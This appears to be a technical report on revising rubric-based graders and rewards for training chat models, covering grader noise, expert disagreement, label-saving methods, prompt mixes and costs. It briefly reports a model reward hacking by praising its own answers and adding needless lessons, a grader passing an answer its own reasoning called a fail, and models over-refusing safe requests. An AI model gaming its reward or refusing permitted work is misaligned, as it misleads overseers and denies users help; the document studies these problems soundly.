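A model grader can label the same answers differently when it reruns the same rubric. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini mark 200 free-form answers as correct or incorrect, and a second run with the identical rubric changed 5.5% of the labels (95% interval 2.8% to 9.6%). A terser version of the rubric changed 4.0% and a wordier one 6.0%, so rewording had no detectable effect beyond that of rerunning the same rubric.

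A team that edits a criterion and sees 5% of verdicts change may therefore be looking at noise. It should run the old wording twice and compare the rate of change with and without the edit. If 5.5% of verdicts change without an edit, detecting a real effect of five further percentage points four times out of five would take roughly 460 answers, which need grader runs but no expert labels. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewording a safety rubric changed 7% to 9% of one grader's verdicts, which looked like the worst instability of any model tested. After subtracting the grader's normal variation of 6.8%, the remaining effect was 1.1% and not statistically significant.

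The noise floor varies a lot between graders and rubrics. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of 510 narrow, self-contained criteria. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), one grader was inconsistent on 2% of criteria written by a strong model and 9% of those written by a weaker one. Precise criteria therefore reduce noise as well as ambiguity.

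Graders are also noisiest on close calls, which are the cases that boundary edits affect. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested graders with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Individual verdicts varied by 0.13% for the steadiest model and 5% to 10% for the least steady, but by about 40% on close calls. Across five runs of the classifier Jev in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the only verdicts that changed were on answers to which Jev gave close to even odds. Some of this noise is avoidable. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) found that a Japanese government safety-testing tool never set the temperature, so its grader ran at the provider's default of 1.0.

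The overall score can stay nearly the same while many individual outcomes change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a rerun with no changes moved the overall score by about a point but changed 21.2% of individual outcomes. Averaging several runs makes verdicts more consistent, but *LLM Judges as Raters* found that it does not make them more accurate.

### When the experts disagree

Grader accuracy is measured as agreement with experts, so disagreement among the experts limits it. Suppose two experts agree on 75% of answers and make independent errors at the same rate. Each is then right about 85% of the time, and a perfect grader would agree with either of them about 85% of the time. The majority view of three such experts would be right about 94% of the time, but labeling 138 answers would then take 414 expert judgments.

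*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and agreement between the grader and physicians fell in the same range. Few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. They mostly agreed on clearly good answers and split on borderline ones, so errors cluster on particular cases and a third opinion may settle little.

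Better wording would probably not remove much of this disagreement. Which criterion was being judged explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds that experts would disagree, but even missing context explained only about 3% of the variation. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A developer who moves a criterion's boundary into contested cases should expect experts to disagree, however carefully it words the rule. Someone then has to choose the policy, because more labels will not settle the disagreement.

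Raw agreement can also make experts look more consistent than they are. In an example from Jarmak, two raters each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 90, but they would agree on 82 by chance. When experts pass nearly every answer, high agreement is weak evidence that they can recognize a violation.

On a fixed budget, having more experts label each answer means labeling fewer answers. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, with a large enough budget and under certain assumptions, labeling more items is better than relabeling the same ones. Having several experts label each answer is most useful while a team is still settling what the criterion means.

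### Combining a few human labels with many grader verdicts

Prediction-powered inference uses a small expert-labeled sample to correct a grader's results on a much larger one. Its simplest form, given in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), subtracts the grader's average error on the labeled sample from its rate on the large one.

Suppose a grader flags 12% of 10,000 answers as violations. On another 200 answers that experts have labeled, it wrongly flags seven and misses one. It overcounts by six in 200, or three percentage points, so the corrected violation rate is 9%. A less accurate grader with 11 false alarms and five misses would need the same correction but leave more uncertainty. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a tuned version of the method that gives less weight to the grader's verdicts when they are less informative.

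| Method | Margin with the 96%-accurate grader | Margin with the 92%-accurate grader |
|---|---|---|
| 200 expert labels alone | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Simple correction | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |
| Tuned correction | 2.4 points | 3.2 points |

Because violations are rare, a grader that is right 92% of the time adds almost nothing under the simple method. The benefit depends on how closely the grader's verdicts track the experts'. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the two sets of verdicts, so a squared correlation of 0.4 saves about 40% of the labels. Gains become worthwhile at about that level, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), because the grader then makes the human sample as informative as one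 about 1.5 times its size. With weak correlation the gain can disappear, and *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal improvement from the tuned method on one set of human preferences.

The correction works even when the grader is biased, provided the labeled answers are a random sample from the same population as the rest and were not used to tune the grader. After an edit, the experts must also have labeled them under the new wording, because labels made under the old wording would give an estimate of how often the model breaks the old rule. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an alternative that builds the grader's detection and false-alarm rates into the estimate, but the result can be biased if those rates differ between types of answer and the analysis does not account for the difference.

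These methods can reduce the number of labels needed to measure how often the trained model breaks the new rule. They help much less when the grader is used as a reward, because reinforcement learning scores one answer at a time, and correcting an average does not identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

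## Can the grader be re-tuned without new expert labels?

Relabeling answers after each criterion edit takes experts' time. Researchers have tried to avoid this by training graders to follow any rule they receive, reusing records of past decisions, and checking graders against each other.

### The tuning loop and the size of the grader

In OpenAI's rule-based reward system, each criterion has its own grader prompt, which describes the policy and asks for a yes or no. To tune one of these prompts, Mu and colleagues followed a simple loop:

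1. Run the prompt on the calibration set.
2. Calculate the grader's accuracy and read its mistakes.
3. Rewrite the prompt to resolve them.
4. Repeat, often a few times, until accuracy is high.

When a criterion changes, staff only have to repeat the loop for that criterion. But the second step requires correct labels for the new wording.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the size of the grader.

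| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Mean accuracy | Flawed answer ranked above the ideal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader was less accurate than a coin toss. The last column, which covers requests the model should comply with, improves faster than accuracy does, probably because the reward's fitted weights can discount or even reverse a verdict that is usually wrong. For example, the medium grader was right only 10% of the time about whether a refusal contained extra material, so reversing its verdict would be right 90% of the time. Chat models trained with weaker graders were about equally safe but refused more safe requests.

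The ranking test in the last column needed no human labels because a language model wrote answers with chosen faults. The researchers used the rules' own grader to help confirm that each answer had those faults, so the test is poor at detecting a criterion that the strongest grader misapplies. It can still detect badly fitted weights or a weak grader.

Even the large grader's accuracy ranged from 82.9% on whether an answer fully complied to 99.6% on threatening language. Current models would probably judge most of these criteria well on the first attempt. They can also do much of the re-tuning. Asgari and colleagues, for example, had Claude Opus 5.5 read a grader's mistakes and revise its checklist. This saves staff time, but the model still needs labels to identify the mistakes.

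Strong graders still disagree with experts on harder criteria. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five current models apply HealthBench criteria and compared their majority verdict with the physicians' majority. The models scored 0.68 on an F1 measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gives at most about 0.5. The comparison is a little harsh, since three of the five were small models, all ran with little or no reasoning, and physicians often disagree with each other on these criteria. Even so, it shows that a grader can understand a criterion's wording and still apply it differently from the experts it is meant to match.

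### Graders trained to follow new rules

An ordinary reward model scores answers by one fixed standard. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced one that reads written principles along with each answer, so that developers could change the reward by changing the principles. To create the training data, a language model picked the better answer in each pair according to one principle at a time. The reward model then learned from random groups of principles, some of them reversed. In each group, the principle that separated the two answers most clearly determined which one counted as preferred.

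During reinforcement learning, the researchers' chat model learned to earn reward by praising its own answers, giving vague advice and adding unnecessary lessons. They wrote a new principle against each habit and describe these additions as markedly effective.

Their measured results for steering the model are more modest. Principles written to favor helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness each raised the score for that quality on a multiple-choice test by two or three percentage points. The harmlessness principles also lowered the helpfulness score from 90% to 86%.

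In SALMON, Sun and colleagues list their chat model as using no human preference annotations, compared with 1.4 million for Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat. Their count leaves out the 160,000 existing human comparisons they used to pre-train the reward model. They used GPT-4 to grade the chatbot tests and left human evaluation for later work. SALMON is therefore early evidence that a new principle can change a reward without new comparisons, but it doesn't show how closely the result matches what people wanted.

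In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly, using principles the reward model had never seen. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 150 and kept 50 for testing. The trained model ordered 81.9% of answer pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the model they started from and 71.4% for the best conventional reward model tested. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5% without special training, so a strong general model could already apply such principles.

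The correct rankings came from four language models, including GPT-4.1 itself. Two people checked each ranking, and the researchers kept the 1,002 that both accepted. That took at least 2,000 human judgments, and throwing out the disputed rankings probably made the test easier. The principles also describe qualities that most readers can recognize, such as an encouraging tone, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how well the grader would apply a rule that requires a clinician's expertise.

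Yu and colleagues came close to editing a criterion with no new labels. They trained a chat model on 2,000 unlabeled prompts, using a reward model guided only by one new principle, which was to favor refusing harmful requests, answering safe ones, and offering gentle alternatives when declining. The trained model wrongly refused safe requests slightly less often, and more of its necessary refusals offered an alternative. These results came from a test whose prompts people had already sorted into safe and unsafe, and a developer with an unusual new boundary would not have such a test.

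A grader may also rely on what usually counts as harmful and ignore an edit that departs from it. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a 9-billion-parameter content classifier to avoid this. They showed it the same content under contradictory policies, so it could find the right label only by reading the policy. For each harm area they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. In some areas they also made small changes to each version, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. They tested the classifier on policies and content it had not seen.

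| Test | CoPE, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside dataset | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

This is good evidence that a small model can learn to follow the policy it is given. It is weaker evidence that CoPE beats the best alternatives, because GPT-4o was already an old model in December 2025. CoPE and GPT-4o tied on the outside dataset, the most independent test. The two lead authors work at Zentropi, which released CoPE and stands to gain if customers come to see moderation as a matter of writing policies. OpenAI and SafetyKit, whose moderation tool produced the initial labels, provided in-kind support.

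CoPE's training also depended on people, but the process spared them most of the labeling. A language model reworded each policy, and SafetyKit labeled the content under both wordings. People then read only the cases where the two labels differed, corrected those labels and clarified the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched almost completely, with an F1 above 0.9. No one reviewed the cases where SafetyKit made the same mistake under both wordings.

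The training method also requires policies that independent readers apply almost identically. Many moderation rules can meet that standard if they are written carefully enough, but the HealthBench criteria probably would not, because physicians often disagree when applying them.

### Past decisions as labels

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses precedents in place of a written rule. Its classifier, built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, searches a library of past cases for the 16 posts most similar to the one being judged. It then takes a vote among the labels of those that are similar enough. When the policy changes, moderators update the labels in the library, and no one has to retrain a model.

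The researchers tested this on posts that set men and women against each other, sorted into four levels of risk. The policy change added exemptions, such as for legal information and factual discussion of one individual, and changed the correct label of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. After the library update, the classifier's average recall (the share of posts at each level that it identified) fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%. The recall of a conventionally fine-tuned model fell from 76.6% to 65.6%, presumably because nobody had retrained it on the new labels.

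The method applies new labels quickly, but it needs many of them. Twenty expert moderators labeled the posts and marked which ones the exemptions covered. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed a new label, roughly 15 times the size of OpenAI's whole calibration set. Cutting the library from 40,000 cases to 1,000 lowered the classifier's F1 from 83.8% to 64.0%.

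The same experiment shows how much examples can add to a written policy. An open model that read the policy but saw no examples had an average recall of about 50% before the change and 46% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. A stronger model would probably have done better, but the policy depended on recognizing sarcasm and implied hostility, and this model could not apply it reliably from the text alone.

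Some workplaces produce labels as a by-product of ordinary work. A software team, for instance, records whether each code change passed its tests and whether the team merged or abandoned it. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) used these outcomes at Meta to tune graders of code written by AI agents. A language model compares the grader's verdicts with the outcomes, proposes edits to the grader's prompt and repeats the process, much as OpenAI's researchers had done by hand.

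Tuning with labels from test results, which required no experts, raised the agreement of a grader based on Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.36 to 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So even a strong grader can gain a lot from labeled examples.

Merge decisions are less reliable labels, since teams also abandon code because it duplicates other work or because a clean-up program closes it. The researchers therefore had a second model, the teacher, read each code change with its outcome and drop the example if nothing in the code explained the outcome. When they deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels, this filter cut the share of wrong labels only from 25% to 20%. It also kept 19 of 22 abandoned changes that they had relabeled as merged. The researchers designed the filter to protect good code, but a safety team would want the opposite bias, because its most dangerous error is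 labeling a violation as acceptable.

Retuning on recent merge decisions raised the grader's agreement from 0.16 to 0.51 on 17 held-out code changes and lowered it from 0.50 to about zero on 16 older ones. The samples are tiny, but the pattern fits a grader that learned the current workflow and no longer fits the old one.

Outcome labels are useful for keeping a grader up to date as its surroundings change. They are much less useful when a criterion is edited, because past outcomes reflect the old standard. For example, a company that changes its rule on fiction about suicide has no record of decisions under the new rule until people start applying it.

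### Agreement among graders

If several graders disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous. This suggests a cheap way to tune a rubric: find the criteria that divide the graders, have a model clarify them, and see whether agreement improves. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026, having fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. (They registered the plan in their own version-control system, not an outside registry, and changed some settings before the evaluation began.)

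They used five graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and three datasets with existing human labels: SummEval, which contains news summaries, HealthBench, and USR Topical-Chat, which contains conversations. The procedure had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 split the SummEval and USR guidelines into separate clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria already served as clauses.
2. All five graders applied every clause to a fifth of the data, and the researchers counted how often each pair of graders disagreed.
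3. Opus rewrote the most disputed clauses once each, after seeing the answers that had divided the graders and the graders' reasons. Where possible, it attached examples of a clear pass and a clear fail.
4. The graders scored the remaining data with the original and the edited rubrics.

As a control, Opus also rewrote an equal number of clauses picked at random from those it had not selected. The researchers used human labels only to evaluate the results. Evaluating all the rubric versions took 129,770 grader requests and cost $237.

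The table compares the clarified rubric with the original and gives 95% intervals in parentheses. Agreement among graders is on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure of agreement with people differs between datasets, so the figures in the last column are not comparable with each other.

| Dataset | Change in agreement among graders | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
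| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR Topical-Chat | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Editing the disputed clauses clearly raised agreement among the graders on SummEval, from 0.577 to 0.646. Editing random clauses produced almost none of this gain, so the disputed clauses were the ones dividing the graders. But agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The interval is consistent with a small effect in either direction, though an improvement of more than about 0.02 is unlikely.

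On the other two datasets, the researchers found no effect that met their criteria. The fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench was not significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. HealthBench was also a weak test, because the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the evaluated items.

On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after Opus clarified the disputed clauses than after it clarified the random ones. None of these differences is statistically reliable, but they don't support the idea that resolving disputes between graders brings their judgments closer to people's.

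Suppose a criterion says that a summary should be relevant. Some graders take this to mean that it should cover every main point, and others that it should leave out minor ones. A model rewrites the criterion to require full coverage, and all the graders now agree. If the experts had meant that minor points should be left out, the graders have converged on the wrong rule. The model could not have worked out from the graders' verdicts which meaning was right.

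Graders can also make the same mistake even when a criterion is clearly worded. One HealthBench criterion requires that an answer not ask the user follow-up questions. Before the main experiment, Han and Kim tested it on an answer made up entirely of follow-up questions, and graders from Anthropic and OpenAI both passed it. The Anthropic model recorded a pass even though its explanation correctly stated that the answer should fail. A check based on agreement between graders would have counted this as a success.

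Reinforcement learning makes mistakes shared between graders more serious, because the chat model learns to produce whatever the grader rewards. A second grader that misapplies the criterion in the same way will also score the result highly. Detecting the problem requires comparing the grades with the judgments of people who know what the criterion was supposed to mean.

Disagreement among graders is still a good way to decide which cases people should read. Han and Kim suggest using it to find ambiguous clauses, then settling them with a few human labels or the original instructions. After a criterion edit, the person who wrote the new rule can often settle a disputed case directly. That may require only a handful of decisions, but they are policy decisions and need someone with the authority to make them.

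### Writing the rule while grading

Shankar and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often don't know what they want before they label anything, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. They watched nine practitioners grade a model's outputs while using a tool that helped turn their criteria into automated checks. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Participants added new criteria when they met unexpected faults and reinterpreted old ones to fit what they were seeing.

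Nine people is a small sample, but the same thing happens in larger projects. CoPE's researchers revised their policies after reading the cases where the two wordings gave different results. Policy experts using OpenAI's moderation method clarify a guideline after labeling examples. In both cases, the labeling was part of writing the rule. Skipping the labeling would save money, but the developer might never notice that the rule gives an unwanted result in some common situation.

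Drift also makes early labels less reliable. If experts change their minds about a criterion after labeling 60 answers, someone has to review those labels before using them to test the grader. Small edits mostly avoid this problem, since a developer who lowers the weight given to an apology probably already knows what they want. Drift matters most when an edit moves a criterion's boundary or applies a rule to a new field.

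Supporters of written criteria can reply that these costs are shrinking. If a capable grader follows clear text from the start, people need to read only a few disputed cases to finish writing the rule and a held-out sample to verify the grader. By the earlier formula, that sample is about 140 answers for one criterion at 90% accuracy. The results from CoPE and RewardAnything make this plausible for rules that ordinary readers apply consistently. Han and Kim's experiment is also consistent with it. When Opus rewrote the whole rubric once, with no information about disagreements, agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. Tuning the wording may gain little when no one supplies new information about what it should mean.

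The reply is less convincing for rules whose meaning depends on examples. Labels substantially improved a strong grader in Meta's experiment with test results, and a few dozen labels substantially improved the checklists that Asgari and colleagues revised. Also, one set of held-out labels is enough for verification only if the grader passes. If it fails, the team will read its mistakes and rewrite the prompt, which turns the held-out labels into tuning labels. The experts then have to label a fresh sample to test the new prompt.

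## What prompts and training runs does a changed rule need?

Even with an edited criterion and an accurate grader, the developer still needs prompts that bring out the behavior the rule governs, and then a training run, to change the chat model.

### How an edit can have no effect

Many rubric-based systems train with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the grader gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group. Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *RubiCap*, give the formula for this comparison, called the advantage:

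advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. An answer whose reward equals the group mean has zero advantage, so it has no effect on training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, discarded unreliable scores by setting an answer's reward to the group mean when two graders strongly disagreed about it.

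The same arithmetic can cancel the effect of a criterion edit. Suppose a developer doubles the weight of a criterion that every answer in the group meets. Each answer's weighted total rises by the same amount, and so does the maximum possible total it is divided by. Subtracting the mean removes the amount added to each answer, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the larger maximum, so every advantage stays the same.

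A new rule about self-harm has no effect on prompts about cooking, or on a self-harm prompt where the model's answers all follow the rule or all break it. If the model breaks the rule in 2% of its answers and gives eight answers per prompt, 85% of these groups of eight contain no violation, and the model learns nothing about the rule from them. On prompts where it breaks the rule 30% of the time, 94% of groups contain both kinds of answer. Prompts near the rule's boundary probably produce more of these mixed groups, because a model is likely to be least consistent there.

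Training can also go badly when an accurate grader's scores vary too little. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a grader with 8 billion parameters matched the reference labels slightly better than one with 1.7 billion, but the model trained with the larger grader scored 0.506, compared with 0.643 for the model trained with the smaller one. The researchers suggest that the larger grader gave too many answers in a group nearly the same score.

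Training also needs both prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer. If every prompt about a topic calls for a refusal, the model can earn full reward by refusing everything on that topic. Adding safe requests that resemble unsafe ones lowers the reward for doing so. Mu and colleagues give an example of over-refusal in which their human-data model declined to discuss strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

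In the earlier example, where the changed rule has the model refuse some fiction about suicide, the developer needs prompts for stories the model should now decline and prompts for similar stories it should still write. With only the first group, the model could learn to refuse all fiction on the subject.

### OpenAI's experiments with the prompt mix

The training prompts in OpenAI's rule-based system consisted of 2,679 that annotators labelled as calling for compliance, 2,679 for a hard refusal and 513 for a soft refusal. Mu and colleagues varied this mix and trained a medium-sized model for each mix.

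When the model was trained on more of the safety prompts, it became safer and refused slightly more safe requests. The style of its refusals improved most. Editing a rule about how the model should refuse may therefore require more prompts than editing a rule about what it should refuse.

Changing the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to compliance prompts produced a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. A developer who adds 500 prompts for a new prohibition may need to add safe prompts too, or the model could become more cautious about requests the prohibition doesn't cover.

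After training on the default mix of prompts, the model handled self-harm requests in a poor style. These prompts were only about a quarter as common as the compliance prompts, so in the third experiment the researchers made the two about equally common. This improved the style without harming the other safety measures. The change probably required no new prompts, since the researchers seem to have drawn from the same fixed set. It did require another training run, and the problem showed up only after the first.

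A developer can save money by looking for the right mix on a smaller model, as OpenAI's researchers did. But the results of reinforcement learning vary a lot, and the researchers averaged five checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from late in each run. A small change after a single run may therefore be noise.

An edit can also make example answers out of date. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on ideal answers that another model had written to fit the policy. The F1 score was 94.1 with both these examples and the rule-based reward, 92.2 without the examples, and 92.3 without the rule-based reward. If an edit changes what an ideal answer looks like, someone has to regenerate the affected examples, though a language model can write them.

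### Finding boundary prompts

OpenAI already had a classifier that could find and sort requests on its four topics. For a topic without one, a developer needs labels for the search itself. If one request in 1,000 concerns the new rule and the developer wants 300 of them, finding them means reading about 300,000 requests. At 500 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), a language model could do this for about $15, at the $0.10 per million tokens that CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (2026) lists for OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna. Checking the search would cost more, because people have to label some requests it accepted and many it rejected to see what it missed.

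Even a good classifier mislabels some prompts. If the agreement rates that Mu and colleagues report hold for their training prompts, their classifier and the annotators disagreed on about 700 of the 5,871, or 12%. The classifier's label determined which rules applied, so the model may have been rewarded for the wrong type of response on some of these prompts. The model still performed well, which suggests that training can work despite some mislabeled prompts. Mislabeling is a bigger problem when an edit moves the boundary between categories, because an old classifier will sort the affected prompts by the old boundary.

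Developers can also generate boundary cases. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety*, did this at Google for image policies:

1. A language model reads the policy and proposes a scene that might lie near its boundary.
2. An image generator produces the scene.
3. The classifier under test and three model raters judge the image separately.
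4. The system keeps the image as a hard case if the raters disagree with each other, or if they all disagree with the classifier.
5. Raters who disagree see each other's arguments and vote again. If they still disagree, three stronger models decide.

One image showed puppies in separate transparent compartments, like products in a vending machine. The confinement may break a rule against exploiting animals, even though the bright shop setting looks harmless.

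Of 392 proposals, 45 became hard cases and only 11 reached the stronger models. At a rate of 45 hard cases per 392 proposals, a developer would need about 2,600 proposals to get 300 hard cases.

The researchers tested these cases as examples in a classifier's prompt, not as training prompts for a chat model. Their public test used 918 images that an older model had misjudged. With the policy alone, the classifier missed 41% of the unsafe images. Adding four relevant examples from a pool of 350 ordinary cases cut this to 30%, and drawing from a pool of 50 hard cases instead cut it to 25%. On real advertisements, where the company had already refined its policy many times, hard cases lowered the miss rate by less than three percentage points.

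Models labeled the generated images. The three initial raters were separate calls to the same model, so they could easily make the same mistake. Two experts trained in the policy labeled 200 images without seeing the models' labels, but they disagreed with each other on 24% of the hard cases and 17% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers never settled these disagreements, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the models' labels were right. Liu, Zhang and colleagues recommend that people inspect disputed examples before using them and review any resulting change in policy.

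Generating boundary cases therefore saves experts from searching for them, but someone who knows the policy still has to decide which side of the boundary each case falls on. If two experts sorted 300 boundary prompts and disagreed as often as these two did, they would make 600 judgments and leave about 72 prompts for someone else to settle. This estimate is rough because text requests may be easier or harder to sort than images.

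### Updating the reward

Testing a rewritten grader prompt takes very little computation. If each call uses 1,500 tokens, testing one criterion on a calibration set of 518 answers takes about 0.8 million tokens, which costs about 8 cents with GPT-6 Luna. A team can afford to repeat the test many times.

Some systems then have to refit the weights that combine the criteria. In OpenAI's system, a language model writes four answers to each prompt: an ideal one, two with chosen flaws and, for requests the model should refuse, one with disallowed content. The policy determines their correct order. The fitting procedure adjusts the weights until each better answer outscores each worse one by at least a set margin. Each answer's total score includes the ordinary reward model's score, so replacing that model also requires refitting the weights.

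Mu and colleagues fitted the weights with all their training prompts but found that about 300 per category were enough for a low error rate. Regrading one criterion on the four answers to each of those 300 prompts would cost about 18 cents with GPT-6 Luna, and fitting the weights adds almost nothing to that cost. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a newer system that, after storing the grader's verdicts, also refits its weights in minutes on an ordinary processor.

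Setting the weights by hand avoids this step, and in OpenAI's tests it lowered the F1 score only from 94.1 to about 93. But the share of hard refusals in the ideal style fell from 77% to 3% with small hand-set weights, and to 68% with weights ten times larger. A developer who edits a style rule therefore has good reason to refit the weights.

With human comparisons, the developer retrains the reward model instead. OpenAI's 27,000 rated answers made up about 1% of its reward-model data, which suggests about 2.7 million answers in all. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. For an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 1,000 tokens per answer, that comes to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 90 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. *PlaylistEval* (2026) prices an hour on the similar H200 at $4, so the full training run would cost about $360.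 Updating the existing reward model with only the new comparisons would cost far less.

The developer has to retrain the language model whether they edit a written criterion or collect new human comparisons, so written criteria can save money only on the steps before retraining.

### The grading bill

During that run, applying a rubric takes more compute than applying a reward model. A run might use 6,700 prompts, about the number in OpenAI's system, with eight answers to each prompt and 20 criteria per answer. A grader that judges each criterion separately would make about 1.07 million calls. At 1,500 input tokens per call, it would process 1.6 billion input tokens.

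Prices for this work vary widely. CostBench lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) gives $0.20 and $1.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and $2 and $12 for the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra. *SeekJudge* (2026) uses $0.04 and $0.20 for a small model on the developer's own hardware.

| Grader | One-word verdicts | Verdicts with a 200-token explanation |
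|---|---|---|
| Small self-hosted model | $65 | $107 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $161 | $268 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $323 | $579 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $3,229 | $5,789 |

A reward model would read each of the 53,600 answers once, which would cost about $3 at 1,500 tokens per answer and the self-hosted rate. The rubric costs 20 times as much at the same rate, and about 1,800 times as much when Terra writes explanations. In OpenAI's system, the developer pays for both.

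There are several ways to lower the bill:

- *Fewer judgments.* OpenAI's system uses 20 features for a hard refusal, but the grader judges only 15 and the system calculates the other five from them. That removes a quarter of the calls.
- *Cached instructions.* GPT-6 Luna costs $0.01 per million tokens for text it has recently processed. If 1,000 of the 1,500 tokens are instructions that repeat from call to call, its bill falls from $161 to about $65, before any charge for storing them.
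- *Several criteria per call.* The system in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) judges up to four at once. *RubricEM* (2026), which trained a model to write long research reports, estimates that scoring everything in one call made grading 60% to 70% cheaper than in an earlier system that sent the whole report again for each criterion.

A cheaper grader can also change what the model learns. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained the same small model with the same rubrics and five graders. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the grader. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five scores is about half the improvement with the best grader. A developer who switches graders to save $100 should check the trained model again.

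Grading also takes time, although it can overlap with other work. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a conventional 8-billion-parameter grader used 25 hours of grading time in one run. A much smaller grader, which read its verdicts from the model's internal state instead of generating text, used 2.3 hours. The whole run took 11 hours 12 minutes with the larger grader and 8 hours 52 minutes with the smaller one. Training the small grader needed 3,766 criterion labels, which GPT-4o supplied for about $2.43. The labels are cheap because they copy GPT-4o's judgments, so they cannot correct a criterion that GPT-4o misapplies.

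### Writing a rubric for every prompt

The calculation so far assumes one set of rules shared across all prompts. Many systems instead use a separate rubric for each prompt, so a general policy change may require thousands of new rubrics.

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Apple, trained models to describe images in detail. For each of 50,000 images, they collected descriptions from five models. One of these models then compared the five descriptions with the trained model's own and wrote criteria for what the trained model had missed or got wrong. This cost about $628, or 1.3 cents per image: $110.75 for writing the criteria and $517.44 for descriptions from the two commercial models. The total excludes the cost of running the other three models, which had open weights, and the cost of reinforcement learning, which used eight H100s and a small local grader.

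The researchers compare this with $5 to $10 per image for commercial human annotation, 400 to 800 times as much. The difference supports using models for this task, but it is between the price of writing rubrics and the price of complete human descriptions. These figures are little help in estimating the cost of human comparisons, which require someone only to choose between finished answers.

Costs also depend on the rubric writer and the task. In *RULER* (2026), a paper on training models to produce vector graphics, having Claude Opus 4.6 write rubrics and ideal drawings for 30,737 prompts cost $2,013, or 6.5 cents per prompt. At these two rates, new rubrics for 6,700 prompts would cost about $84 to $440.

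Rubrics like those in RubiCap target the model's current weaknesses, which makes its answers more likely to differ on them. But the weaknesses change as the model improves. Rewriting the rubrics throughout training would keep them relevant, but Huang and colleagues expect that to be far more expensive and to slow every training step.

### What a training run costs

Published computing times for rubric-based reinforcement learning differ by a factor of more than 70. *ARES* (2026), which generates rubrics automatically, used about 140 GPU-hours (hours on one training chip) for all its training runs. RubricEM's main run used 10,368.

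| Training | Reported computation | Cost at $4 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| *ARES*, all runs | About 140 hours on A100s | $560 |
| *RubricEM*, one 600-step experiment | About 2,700 to 3,100 hours on H100s | $11,000 to $12,000 |
| *RubricEM*, main run | 10,368 hours on H100s | $41,000 |

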